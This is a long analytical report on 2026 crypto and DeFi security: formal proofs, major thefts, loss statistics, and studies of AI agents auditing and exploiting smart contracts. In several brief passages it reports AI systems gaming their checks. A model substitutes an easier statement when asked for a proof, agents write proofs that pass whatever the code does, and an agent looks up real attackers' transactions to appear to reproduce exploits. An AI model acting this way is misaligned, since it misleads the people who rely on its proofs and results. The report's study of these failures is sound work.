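Ethereum contracts are convenient to prove correct because the blockchain limits each one to 24 kilobytes and researchers had already written a formal description of the machine that runs them. Trail of Bits had no such starting point when it reviewed the Miden virtual machine, a project Dahlgren describes. Part of the review covered Miden's core library, a set of cryptographic routines in a new low-level language with almost no developer tools.

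The firm's agents spent six months building tools. The decompiler, which turns low-level code back into something easier to read, took the most work. Claude planned and wrote it, and another AI agent, Codex, reviewed the changes. After each new feature, agents decompiled a random set of routines and compared the results with the originals. The firm chose to have the decompiler support only part of the language because it wanted the output to be correct.

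The missing input check that the tools exposed is a familiar kind of flaw. It could have let the party generating a proof forge signatures. Dahlgren credits the tools in general with finding such problems, and lists the 95 machine-checked proofs as an additional result. The case is good evidence that agents can build tools that expose flaws, but weaker evidence that the proofs exposed any. The proofs cover a large component of the library, not all of Miden.

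Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* bears more directly on the choice between proving code correct and searching it for bugs. While proving critical parts of the Monad blockchain correct, the company found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. If that is typical, proof will catch flaws that survive repeated AI scans. However, this is one company's account of its own work, and a later model might have found the same bugs.

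### What a proof leaves open

Cryptographic software has a longer record of how formal verification fails. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) reviews nine years of HACL*, a library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Twice, the developers found errors in the specification, the formal statement of what the code should do. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unproven code that support 135,000 lines generated from proven source. Bhargavan says the large proven components have stayed free of bugs across several projects. He works on these libraries, but his account includes a bug he introduced.

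The proven parts of the code have held up well, and the problems have come from what developers left out or specified wrongly. AI adds new ways to specify things wrongly. Buterin once asked a model to prove a statement, and it substituted an easier one. The Ethereum Foundation's security team has seen agents write proofs that succeed whatever the code does, according to Coinspeaker's *AI Agents & Ethereum Protocol Security*. Lean accepts such a proof because it contains no logical error, so people have to notice that it is useless. zkSecurity expects checking specifications and assumptions to become its own discipline, which would give auditors a new kind of report to review.

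Buterin also concedes that no proof can show that a program does what people want, because nobody can write down human intentions in full. He treats tests and proofs as ways of stating the same intention several times so that a computer can find where the versions conflict, but this method can't detect a rule that was left out of every version.

Proofs must also account for other contracts. *Neuroforger (2026)* notes that many violations arise from unforeseen interactions between contracts. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou deal with part of this by assuming nothing about the code that a contract calls, so the proof holds whatever that code does. But a lending contract that follows its rules will still make a bad loan if its price feed is wrong. Their method also leaves out the computing allowance that each transaction needs, so it would not detect a function that had stopped working because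 of Ethereum's December 2025 cap.

Missing specifications are a particular problem for old contracts. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that startups and the large AI labs are building systems meant to verify software in hours or days, while experts need years to do it by hand. But someone has to define how the software should behave before such a system can start. The developers of a contract from 2021 may have left the project, and they may never have written down how it should work.

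In a day or two, an agent could describe the savings contract from 2022 and prove that the code matches the description, but the flaw in the contract's business logic would remain in both. A rule that nobody can withdraw more than their deposit plus interest might expose the flaw, but somebody has to think of that rule and know how much interest the developers meant to pay. This is much the same work as a good audit of business logic. But once the rule is right, the proof covers every sequence of calls, and nobody has to repeat the search when a better model comes out.

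Mitchell Amador, the chief executive of Immunefi, holds a position between the two views. He expects three to four dangerous years, followed by code that attackers cannot breach. The proofs of existing contracts make the second part of his forecast more believable, at least for small programs with clear rules. But "cannot breach" is too strong, because price feeds can still be wrong and thieves can still steal keys.

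The forecast is also more reassuring for new code than for old. An immutable contract from 2021 will still run the same code in 2030, and better methods will help its depositors only if somebody applies them to that contract. If an attempted proof reveals a flaw that nobody can repair, depositors can only follow Aráoz's advice to withdraw their money.

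## The view that most money is lost through keys and suppliers

Some in the industry argue that thieves take most of the money by misusing keys and signing systems or by going through an outside supplier, and that a perfect contract would not have stopped them. They therefore think flaws in contracts are the smaller danger. The audit firms and the advocates of proof disagree about the remedy, but both want to remove those flaws.

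Marc Zeller made this argument in reply to Aráoz's advice to leave DeFi. Zeller founded the Aave Chan Initiative, a group active in the governance of the lending protocol Aave. According to CryptoPotato, he said fewer than 10% of DeFi issues in the past year came from code flaws and blamed most of the others on poor risk settings, mismanaged collateral and weak operational security. Sam McPherson, co-founder of the DeFi developer Phoenix Labs, called the contracts of the biggest platforms "quite safe these days." In July 2026, Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, said fears of a DeFi "hackpocalypse" had been a "false alarm," according to Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026).

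All three work in DeFi or invest in it, so they have as much to gain from reassuring people as the audit firms have from alarming them. But most of the largest thefts of 2026 support their view.

### Drift, KelpDAO and Binance

On 1 April 2026, attackers stole about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. According to Hacken's second-quarter report, they had spent roughly six months on social engineering, manipulating Drift's team to get past its security. They obtained transaction approvals that members of Drift's security council had signed in advance. Drift required more than one signature, but it had no timelock, an enforced delay between approval and execution that gives a team time to cancel. Once the attackers used the approvals, they emptied the vaults in about twelve minutes.

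KelpDAO lost about $292 million on 18 April through a supplier, LayerZero. KelpDAO's rsETH token moved between blockchains over a bridge that relied on LayerZero, and a single verifier in LayerZero's own infrastructure had to confirm each transfer. Attackers compromised the verifier and got the bridge to release about 116,500 unbacked rsETH. They then borrowed against these tokens on Aave, leaving about $177 million of bad debt that a separate backstop later covered. The attackers didn't have to break Aave's contracts, which supports McPherson's view, but Aave's lenders were still exposed.

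Hacken attributes both thefts to North Korean operators and says a conventional code audit would have caught neither. But a wider review could have flagged the missing delay and the single verifier, which were design choices. Projects like these would gain more from a review with a wider scope than from repeating the same audit.

The theft from Binance, the largest crypto exchange, on 29 October 2026 was more than ten times the size of the two April thefts combined. The next day, Binance estimated the impact at about $6.3 billion in its *Security Incident Update* and said it had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. The attackers had instead reached the systems that use the keys to sign transactions.

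They took months to get there. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarizes the company's account:

- In June, an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded tampered software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.
- In September, the attackers drew another employee into a fake recruitment process, which ended with a coding assignment that contained malware. Binance's security software did not detect it, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*.
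- On 20 October, they used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take over two other engineers' machines.
- Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to reach the wallet systems and start the withdrawals.

Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it had also named in the Bybit theft. Kim Jong Un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation." Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *FBI blames North Korea for US$6 billion Binance crypto hack* consider the Binance theft the largest crypto theft on record. A smart contract auditor would have had no reason to look at any of the steps that led to it.

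The AI in this story was an internal company tool with too much access. The engineer who writes the blog Tech Trenches argues that the attackers didn't need any new AI capability to get in. The blog also covers a smaller supplier case from the same day, in which the betting site Polymarket paused trading after someone served malicious code through a third-party monitoring script. A wallet tied to the theft held about $2.65 million.

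AI could also make this kind of theft easier. Hacken's Ajayi told Cointelegraph that attackers can use AI to pick out vulnerable employees and write convincing messages. In the same article, the analytics firm Chainalysis said AI-enabled scams took in $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for traditional ones. If AI helps thieves deceive staff as much as it helps them search code, a company that spends its whole security budget on re-audits does nothing about the larger source of losses.

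### Thefts by number and by value

Flaws in contracts cause most of the incidents but a small part of the losses:

| Source and period | Flaws in contracts, by number | Flaws in contracts, by value |
|---|---|---|
| CertiK, first half of 2026 | 204 of 344 (59%) | $151.6 million of $1,315.7 million (11.5%) |
| Hacken, second quarter of 2026 | 44 of 67 (66%) | $87.7 million of $764.0 million (11.5%) |
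| Hacken, third quarter of 2026 | 71 of 107 (66%) | $228 million of $1,180 million (19%) |

Both firms count thefts across all of crypto, including exchanges. CertiK's other main classes are wallet compromise, with $444.5 million lost in 33 incidents, and phishing, with $366.3 million lost in 63. In phishing, fraudsters trick people into giving up access or funds. Hacken groups stolen keys, misused signing systems and compromised infrastructure together. In the second quarter, this group had 21 incidents and $674.9 million in losses, or 88.3% of the total.

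The two shares differ because the average key theft is so much larger. In CertiK's data, a code flaw cost $743,000 on average and a wallet compromise $13.5 million. If contract flaws make up a share *f* of incidents, and the average incident of any other kind costs *r* times as much, their share of losses is

*f* / (*f* + *r*(1 − *f*)).

With CertiK's *f* of 59% and *r* of about 11.2, this gives 11.5%. The shares would be equal only if *r* were 1.

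A plausible reason for such a high *r* is that a flaw in one contract usually exposes the money in that contract, while a signing system may control an organization's whole treasury. Attackers willing to spend six months on one target will also choose one that holds a lot of money.

But *r* depends heavily on a few incidents. Without Drift and KelpDAO, contract flaws would account for 47% of the value lost in Hacken's second-quarter figures. Excluding the largest thefts would be a poor way to measure risk, since they account for most of the losses, but their effect on the share shows that a single quarter's figure is unstable. Hacken attributed about 26% of losses in the second quarter of 2025 to contract flaws.

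Zeller's "fewer than 10%" is therefore close to code bugs' recent share of the money lost, but far from their share of the number of incidents. An unqualified claim about "issues" can easily be read as referring to the number of incidents, which would make it wrong. DL News' *Crypto industry reels as April sees highest number of hacks ever* reports that code bugs caused the vast majority of that month's incidents. Robert, a developer at Polaris Finance and another of Aráoz's critics, called contract exploits "almost non-existent," but Hacken counted 44 in that same quarter.

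Zeller was also talking about DeFi rather than all of crypto, and the share of DeFi losses from each cause changes from year to year. According to CryptoSlate's *DeFi's old hack vectors are fading*, flaws in protocol logic caused 89.1% of losses in 2025. The article's yearly totals match those of Immunefi, which counts only losses from exploits of DeFi protocols. The security company DeepStrike reports Immunefi's 2025 total as $680 million, so the flaws cost roughly $606 million.

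That sum would be only about 15% of the $4 billion that Hacken counted across crypto in 2025, a total that includes Bybit. The same losses can make up nine-tenths of a smaller total. The nine-tenths figure is more useful to someone choosing a DeFi protocol, while someone choosing between a protocol and an exchange needs both.

### Was it a false alarm?

Qureshi said that even with April's thefts, attackers were stealing less money per month in 2026 than before, and that the median theft was getting smaller from year to year. Cointelegraph quotes no figures or comparison year for these claims, but other counts allow a rough test.

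| Losses per month | Earlier period | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All crypto, Hacken | $333 million (2025) | $208 million |
| All crypto without Bybit, Hacken | $212 million (2025) | $208 million |
| All crypto without Bybit, CertiK | $171 million (first half of 2025) | $219 million |

The first row supports Qureshi, but Bybit accounts for nearly all of the fall. Without it, Hacken's figures are flat and CertiK's show a rise of about 28%.

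The claim is weaker for DeFi alone. Hacken's quarterly figures show that monthly DeFi losses in the first half of 2026 were roughly three times the average for 2024 and 2025, because of the losses at Drift and KelpDAO. Qureshi would still be right if he was comparing 2026 with 2022, when Immunefi counted $2.62 billion in DeFi losses, or $218 million a month.

The second claim, about the median, matches Immunefi's data, in which the median loss fell from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025. CertiK's median for the first half of 2026 was $138,703, but it covers every kind of incident, so it doesn't continue Immunefi's series.

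The median loss can fall even if security hasn't improved. Suppose nine protocols are robbed one year, with a median loss of $1.5 million. The next year has nine thefts of the same sizes, plus ten of $100,000 each. The median drops to $100,000, although nobody is safer and ten more projects have lost money. Cheap searches of small contracts should lower the median in the same way, by adding many small thefts.

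The size of the largest contract exploits is better evidence for Qureshi. The biggest loss that Hacken recorded from a pure contract flaw in the second quarter was $18.4 million, at Rhea Finance. If AI had given attackers a way into the best-funded protocols, which hold billions of dollars, much larger thefts should have followed. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) also quotes Immunefi's Amador as saying that "protocol security has improved dramatically."

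The number of thefts, however, rose. The Defiant's *Q2 2026 Sets All-Time High for DeFi Hack Count* (2026) reports about 70 exploits between the start of April and mid-June, roughly double the previous quarterly record. So fears that AI would empty the largest protocols had not come true by July, but small thefts had become much more common.

Qureshi also spoke before the third quarter ended. Hacken's count of contract exploits then rose from 44 to 71, and losses from them from $87.7 million to $228 million. Other incidents rose almost as fast, from 23 to 36, so whatever drove the increase was not specific to contracts and gives little reason to revive the alarm.

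### Flaws in code that is not a contract

Some large losses fall under neither contracts nor keys. One was at Liquid, a side network for bitcoin built by the company Blockstream and run with a federation of more than 80 firms. Users lock up bitcoin and receive an equal amount of a token called L-BTC. On 6 September 2026, attackers withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from a reserve of roughly 4,200.

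The attackers used a flaw in Elements, the software that runs the Liquid Network, to create L-BTC with no bitcoin behind it. They did not steal the federation's keys. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream's Liquid Network* reports that the federation requires 11 of its 15 keys to approve a withdrawal, and that the transaction carried exactly 11 valid signatures. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Liquid Network-Hack* (2026), the federation checked whether the withdrawal address was authorized but not whether the L-BTC had backing.

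A Blockstream developer had apparently written a fix on 3 August, but the company did not release it until after the theft. In that case, releasing the fix would have helped more than another audit, which might have told Blockstream only what one of its developers already knew.

The attackers called themselves white hats and returned most of the money. *'White hat' hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that they kept about $47 million as a "reward." Blockstream rejected this and calls it theft, according to *Adam Back's Blockstream fights for USD 50 million after Liquid hack* (Crypto Valley Journal, 2026).

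The Liquid theft fits neither side of the argument, because Liquid's software, Elements, is not a smart contract and the keys worked as intended. Hacken's third-quarter total for contract exploits is less than the $320 million that left Liquid, so the firm must have either put the theft in another category or counted only the part that the attackers kept. If Hacken's $1.18 billion total for the quarter includes all $320 million in another category, counting the theft as a code flaw would raise code's share of losses from 19% to 46%.

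Coldcard, a device that keeps bitcoin keys offline, raises the same difficulty. Its users' losses in 2026 also came from a flaw in code that was not a smart contract. An analyst could reasonably count them either as key compromise, because the device exists to protect keys, or as a software flaw.

Some smaller thefts are also hard to classify. Hacken puts the $6.7 million theft from TrustedVolumes in the same class as stolen keys, although the cause was a missing check on who could authorize orders. Counting it as a contract flaw would raise the contract share for the second quarter only from 11.5% to 12.4%. CertiK says Drift and KelpDAO drove its wallet total of $444.5 million, but the two thefts add up to $576 million, so at least part of that money must belong to another class. This doesn't affect the contract share, because each theft was larger than CertiK's whole total for code flaws.

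To judge the effect of AI, it is more useful to separate flaws that someone can find by studying code from thefts that require a way into an organization. Liquid and Coldcard then belong in the same group as the contracts. Easier searching for flaws is therefore a bigger danger than the contract figures suggest, but re-auditing old contracts addresses only part of that danger.

### Small losses and the people who bear them

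Ajayi agrees that keys and human error still cause most losses, but warns against confusing "not dominant yet" with "not coming." A small cause of losses can grow without its share showing it. Contract flaws caused about 16% of losses in Hacken's second and third quarters combined. Adding Binance alone to the total would cut this to less than 4%, even though contracts would be no safer.

The number of incidents is a better guide to growth. CertiK's total barely changed, from 345 in the first half of 2025 to 344 in the first half of 2026. But phishing incidents fell from 132 to 63, so all other incidents rose by about a third, from 213 to 281. CertiK also reports 73 exploits of contracts over a year old in the first half of 2026, up from 45 in all of 2025. These figures don't show that AI caused either increase.

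Dollar totals also count every lost dollar equally, whoever bears the loss. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses in full, and by 3 November it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion and replaced 98% of the affected assets. A small protocol may have no reserves to repay its users. In Hacken's second-quarter figures, the three types of contract flaw with the smallest losses per incident accounted for eleven thefts totalling about $1.3 million. That is less than 0.2% of the quarter's losses, but each theft could have taken everything a small project held.

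For depositors, the important figure is DeFi's losses as a share of the assets it holds. Protos cites a Pigi Finance estimate that protocol exploits take 3.37% of DeFi assets a year, based on five years of data that exclude bridges, exchanges, wallet thefts and phishing. That looks high for recent years, since Immunefi's loss figure of $680 million for 2025 is only about 0.55% of the $123.6 billion that Hu and colleagues say smart contracts hold. A 3% yield stops being worth it at a yearly risk of 1%, which is well below Pigi Finance's estimate but above the 0.55%. Neither figure applies directly to a particular old contract, which may be much safer or much more dangerous than average.

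If samczsun is right that audits, tests and bounties pushed attackers toward stealing keys, then contract flaws account for a small share of the money lost partly because code is audited, and it would be a mistake to cut back on code review because that share is small. The figures support spending more on securing keys and suppliers, but they can't show how much a project could safely save on audits.

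How a project should divide its security budget depends on what it has to protect. An exchange that controls its customers' funds should worry most about its staff and signing systems. A protocol with an upgrade key has to protect both the key and the code. Wasabi Protocol lost $5 million when attackers used a compromised administrator key to install a malicious upgrade. If a contract is immutable and has no privileged keys, its users can still lose their own keys or visit a compromised website. But the safety of their shared pool of money depends mainly on the code and the outside services it relies on, such as price feeds, so Zeller's 10% is almost no help in judging the risk.

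## Do newer AI models find flaws that earlier audits missed?

When a contract's safety depends mainly on its code, a re-audit is worth buying only if today's reviewers would find something that the first ones missed. In 2026, the audit firm Dedaub tested this by having AI agents review the code from eight of its past audits, all completed without AI. The agents worked without the original reports. They missed almost half of the serious bugs in those reports, but found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed.

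### Eight audits done again

Mansouri published the results in *AI Smart Contract Audit* in November 2026. Six of the eight projects used Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts, one used Move, and one ran on the blockchain TON. The projects ranged from a few hundred lines of code to more than 12,000, and each original audit had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days. The eight reports listed 61 serious bugs: 8 critical, 14 high and 39 medium.

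Dedaub gave the agents the code without hints. In the simplest setup, a leading model got one short prompt asking for an audit. Other setups added checklists or had a model sort through the output of security scanners. The most elaborate pipelines mapped the protocol, searched for problems in parallel, and tried to prove each problem before reporting it. An AI program then matched the findings to the original reports. Dedaub's staff reviewed each agent's ten most severe findings per audit and checked by hand anything rated medium or above.

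Dedaub ran the test in June 2026 and again about four months later with newer models. The six Solidity audits contained 22 serious bugs. The median agent found 23% of them (about 5) in June and 45% (about 10) in the later run. The share of bugs that at least one agent caught rose from 59% to 73%.

Across all eight audits, the agents together found 32 of the 61 bugs, or 52%, but results varied widely by language. They found 16 of the 22 bugs in the Solidity audits and only 9 of the 28 in the Move audit (up from 3 in June). By subtraction, they found 7 of the 11 in the TON audit. The Move audit accounts for 19 of the 29 misses, and without it the agents' share would be 70%. Since most old Ethereum contracts use Solidity, the 70% figure is more relevant to them.

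Adding the 16 new bugs to the 61 in the reports gives 77 known serious bugs:

| Severity | Known bugs | Found by the auditors | Found by at least one agent | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| High | 16 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Medium | 53 | 39 | 29 | 15 |
| Total | 77 | 61 | 48 | 32 |

For an old contract, the 16 new bugs matter more than the 32 that the agents rediscovered, because the developers have presumably fixed the bugs in the original report. All the agents combined found an average of two new bugs per project. A single agent's ten most severe findings per audit included, on average, about 1.1 new serious bugs and 4.5 bugs from the original report. The agents themselves rated the rest as low-severity or informational.

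This is the most direct evidence for the July warning, but it is less alarming than the warning might suggest. The auditors had found every known critical bug and all but two of the high-severity ones. Most of the bugs they missed were rated medium, which auditors tend to use when the losses would be limited or the bug could be exploited only under unusual conditions. Some of the 16 bugs may also never have reached users, because developers often rewrite code between an audit and deployment.

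Mansouri concludes that AI agents can't yet replace an audit, because an auditor has to find as many bugs as possible in a particular protocol and judge whether it is ready to deploy. AI is already good at bug bounty hunting, which only requires finding one serious bug in any protocol. A thief's task is similar, so an agent that misses half of the bugs would be a poor auditor but could still be very useful to an attacker with thousands of contracts to choose from.

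The study has several limits. A single bug changes the overall percentage by more than a point and a half, and Dedaub ran each agent only once, so nobody can tell how much of a score was luck. Dedaub also chose the audits, judged the findings, and sells the kind of audit its conclusion favors, in which people use AI. The study compared people alone with AI alone, so it didn't measure how well they work together. Auditors increasingly work that way, using agents to build tools for their own review, as Dahlgren describes in the case of Miden.

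That last limitation matters less for old contracts. Auditors did nearly all their work in 2021 and 2022 without capable AI agents, so the contracts they reviewed then are comparable to the code in Dedaub's test.

A model might also have seen one of the reports in its training data, if Dedaub published it early enough. This could inflate the 32 matches, but it is less likely to explain the 16 new bugs, which were not in the reports.

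### Estimating what both searches missed

Comparing the flaws found in two searches of the same code gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch carries marks.

In Dedaub's test, the auditors found 61 bugs, the agents found 48, and 32 bugs were common to both. The agents therefore caught 32 of the auditors' 61, or about 52%. If they were equally good at finding all the other bugs, their 48 would be about 52% of the total, *N*:

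*N* ≈ 61 × 48 / 32 ≈ 92

The two searches together found 77 serious bugs, so about 15 more may remain. This is an illustration, not one of Dedaub's results, and the estimate is probably too low.

The formula assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. But people and agents both tend to find the obvious bugs, so their findings overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the code look more thoroughly searched than it is. Suppose a project has 50 obvious bugs, which each search has an 80% chance of finding, and 50 subtle ones, which each search has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each search will find 45 bugs, with 32.5 in common. The formula then gives an estimate of 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 bugs, when there are actually 100.

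Dedaub's figures show some of this effect. Applying the formula to each severity level separately gives 8 critical bugs, 16.5 high and 75.4 medium, or about 100 in total. That would leave 23 bugs unfound instead of 15, nearly all of them medium. Even 23 may be too low, because bugs of the same severity can differ greatly in how hard they are to find.

BlockSec, another blockchain security company, tested eight AI agents on past incidents. According to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'*, nearly all of the agents caught six incidents that involved well-known patterns. All eight missed four others, and another five were each caught by only one agent. A team that runs several agents on an old contract may therefore see them agree on the familiar flaws and wrongly conclude that no others remain.

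### How much of the gain comes from the models

Most of the improvement between Dedaub's two runs came from better models. In June, a leading model given a single prompt found 23% of the serious Solidity bugs, and the best purpose-built agent found 40%. Four months later, a current flagship model given a single prompt found 45%, more than the best agent had found in June.

Pipelines still help. The best one reached 60% in the later run, although Dedaub had repeated it on only four of the six Solidity audits. It cost $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for the single prompt. The gap between plain models and pipelines has hardly changed in percentage points, falling from 17 to 15. Mansouri says the gap is closing, which is true of the ratio between their scores.

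Ready-made instructions can also help a model, but they have weaknesses. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected 83 "skills," packages of knowledge and procedures that an agent can load when needed. They tested these with seven combinations of agent and model on EVMbench, a benchmark built from flaws reported in past audit contests. Most of the skills were lightweight, and they covered some kinds of flaw more fully than others. Getting agents to load them at the right moment was a key bottleneck. EVMbench scores should also be read with caution because OpenZeppelin found leaked answers in the benchmark.

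A test on ordinary software covers a longer period and checks more carefully for leaked answers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Anthropic collected 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. A logic bug breaks a rule that the software should follow, much like the business-logic flaws that are hard to find in smart contracts. Each model received the unrepaired source code but not the rule, and had to produce an input that triggered the bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, and the recent Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

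Some of that rise may come from models remembering the bugs. When Anthropic asked the models about the bugs without showing them the code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024. Of the nine bugs (out of 21) that no model recognized, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. The newer models are clearly better, but 5 of 9 is a fairer score for Mythos 5.2 than its overall 15 of 21.

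In the same runs, the models found 316 other bugs in the old versions of these projects. The maintainers already knew of or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the remaining 127. An AI judge verified these findings, so the exact number is uncertain. Still, the models kept finding flaws in widely used projects that many people have examined.

Anthropic also tried giving the model the rule that each bug violated. In code review, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs without the rule and 20 with it. When the model tried to argue informally that the code was correct and looked for where the argument failed, it found 8 without the rule and all 21 with it. This fits Dedaub's observation that the medium-severity bugs that agents still miss tend to involve business logic, accounting and the protocol's own specification. BlockSec likewise found that agents respond strongly to context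 from people.

A team that wants its old contract scanned should first write down what the contract must never do. For the 2022 savings contract, an agent that knows how interest is supposed to accrue is much more likely to notice that the code calculates it wrongly. The gain will probably be smaller than in Anthropic's test, where the researchers already knew which rule the code violated. A team would have to list many rules and hope to include the important one.

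### The Zcash flaw

In one well-documented case, Taylor Hornby found a serious flaw in old, much-reviewed Zcash code with the help of a new model, Claude Opus 4.8. The code was a cryptographic circuit, not a smart contract. When Zcash users hide a transaction, they attach a proof that it follows the rules, and the circuit is the set of equations the proof must satisfy. If an equation is missing, the network may accept a proof of something false.

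According to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026), Shielded Labs, one of the groups that develop Zcash, hired Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws before attackers did. Hornby knew Zcash well and used both traditional methods and AI. On 29 May, Hornby found a missing constraint during a review focused narrowly on the circuit behind Orchard, the newest of Zcash's hidden pools of money. The AI model used in the review had been released the day before and ran inside an agent that Hornby had built, with custom prompts.

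With the model's help, Hornby confirmed on a private test network that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit coins. The flaw had existed since Orchard launched in May 2022, and many expert cryptographers had examined the system in those four years without noticing it.

The developers had to make the repair carefully because anyone who compared the old and new code could have worked out the flaw. *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, an account by the Zcash Open Development Lab, explains how they did this. Hornby reported the problem just before midnight on 29 May, and the lab's engineers confirmed it within hours. They privately asked miners and exchanges to install an update that switched Orchard off, which revealed little about where the flaw was. The first attempt to activate the update failed, and a second version took effect about two hours later than planned.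 After about 24 hours without Orchard transactions, a full upgrade on 3 June replaced the circuit and restored them.

The lab found no sign that anyone had used the flaw. Zcash records how much money enters and leaves each pool, which protects the overall limit of 21 million coins. But these records can't reveal counterfeit coins that stayed inside Orchard, and Wilcox and colleagues concede that no cryptographic check can now rule them out. They think earlier use is unlikely because so few people could have found the flaw. Shielded Labs is exploring an upgrade that would move all the coins to a new pool and count them on the way, which would give firmer evidence of whether any counterfeits exist.

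Eli Ben-Sasson, a cryptographer who helped create Zcash, told Bloomberg that the project had been lucky and that criminals would find some other flaws first. Luck played a part, but Shielded Labs had also paid a specialist to keep looking for them.

The model's contribution is harder to determine. Hornby had worked with AI tools since April and found the flaw one day after the new model came out, which suggests that the model made a difference. But Hornby also had expert knowledge, used a purpose-built agent and chose to concentrate on one circuit. Running the same agent with the same prompts on the previous model would help separate these causes.

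In a further audit that began on 8 June, two consultants from zkSecurity (2026) spent a week reviewing the most important parts of the code and found no flaw affecting the deployed protocol. They also produced a computer-checked proof that Orchard's main circuit meets its specification. The firm had translated the circuit into the proof system by hand with help from AI, so the proven version could differ from the one in use. zkSecurity still thinks its process would very probably have exposed another equally serious flaw.

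AI has also found flaws in cryptographic code outside Zcash. *AI meets Cryptography* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports seven confirmed bugs in an experimental library from the internet company Cloudflare, four in a library from the wallet company Bron Labs, and a critical one in OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Developers have fixed all of them. Like the Zcash flaw, these bugs may overstate how much AI will find in ordinary contracts, because few people can read cryptographic code and earlier reviewers probably missed more in it.

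### Tests on contracts that attackers had already robbed

An older and larger experiment measured how well AI agents exploit contracts with known flaws. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in a research program run with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an agent received the source code and a private copy of the blockchain from a chosen point in its history. The agent had 60 minutes to find a flaw and exploit it for profit in simulation, and each model got eight attempts.

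Ten models together succeeded on 207 of the 405 contracts. Their training data could have included descriptions of many of these attacks, so the researchers separately counted attacks that took place after that data ended. There were 34 of these, according to CyberInsider. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together reproduced 19 of them, or 56%, taking up to $4.6 million in simulated money. A year earlier, agents had reproduced only 2%. Two of the contracts accounted for 92% of the dollar total, so it is less informative than the success rate.

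The same study included the search of 2,849 recently deployed contracts, which barely paid for itself. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two previously unknown flaws. An independent white hat rescued the money that one flaw put at risk, and an attacker exploited the other.

Neither experiment measures what AI would find in old, audited code. The chance *p* that a search turns up a usable flaw is the product of two quantities:

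*p* = *ρ* × *s*

Here *ρ* is the share of contracts that contain such a flaw, as in the model by Gervais and Zhou, and *s* is the chance that an agent finds and exploits a flaw when there is one. Every contract in SCONE-bench had a flaw that an attacker had already used, so *ρ* was 1 and the test measured only *s*. A score of 56% is therefore a success rate on contracts known to be flawed, not the share of all contracts that an agent could rob.

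The search of 2,849 contracts measures *p*, at about one in 1,400, but for a very different group of contracts. The researchers started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, between April and October 2025, and kept tokens with published source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available for trading. They didn't select for age or past audits. An audited lending contract from 2021 has had more review and more years of exposure to attackers, which should lower *ρ*, but it is also more complicated than a typical token, which could raise it.

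In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 12 attacks reported after the start of the year, too late to be in any of the models' training data (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview reproduced all 12, taking $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Because *s* has reached 100% on this set, the benchmark can't show how much further models have improved since. Attackers had already found these flaws, so the models may do worse on subtler ones. For old contracts, the main thing left to measure is *ρ*, the share that still contain a flaw the new tools could find.

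Leaked answers can easily distort such tests. MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can't Break The System* describes how two researchers at the investment firm a16z tested an agent running GPT-5.4 on 20 past attacks that had manipulated prices. The agent appeared to reproduce 10, but it had been looking up the real attackers' transactions. After the researchers cut off that access, it reproduced only 2, though it identified the underlying flaw in every failed case. An auditor needs only to find the flaw, so an agent that scores poorly at building exploits can already be useful for defense.

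*SmartMemory* (2026) addresses the question of unknown flaws in working code more directly, because it studies live applications. It presents an AI agent that looks for mismatches between a contract and the outside software that communicates with it. Working with a professional audit firm, the researchers ran the agent on 325 live applications. It gave 69 warnings, and people confirmed 55 as real mismatches. Of these, 36 were exploitable, and the developers acknowledged and fixed all 36. That is about one exploitable flaw for every nine applications, far above the one in 1,400 from the Anthropic study. The rate doesn't apply to contracts in general, because the researchers chose applications that depend on this kind of communication. Still, it suggests that searching for one neglected class of flaw can find more than a quick general scan.

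### Separating real flaws from false alarms

Someone has to check an agent's finding before it can be considered a real flaw. Ethereum Foundation (2026) researchers, who use agents to search for bugs, say teams elsewhere have also settled on giving a capable model the code, letting it search, and sorting through the results. They say the sorting is the hard part because the agents produce so much "confident-sounding noise."

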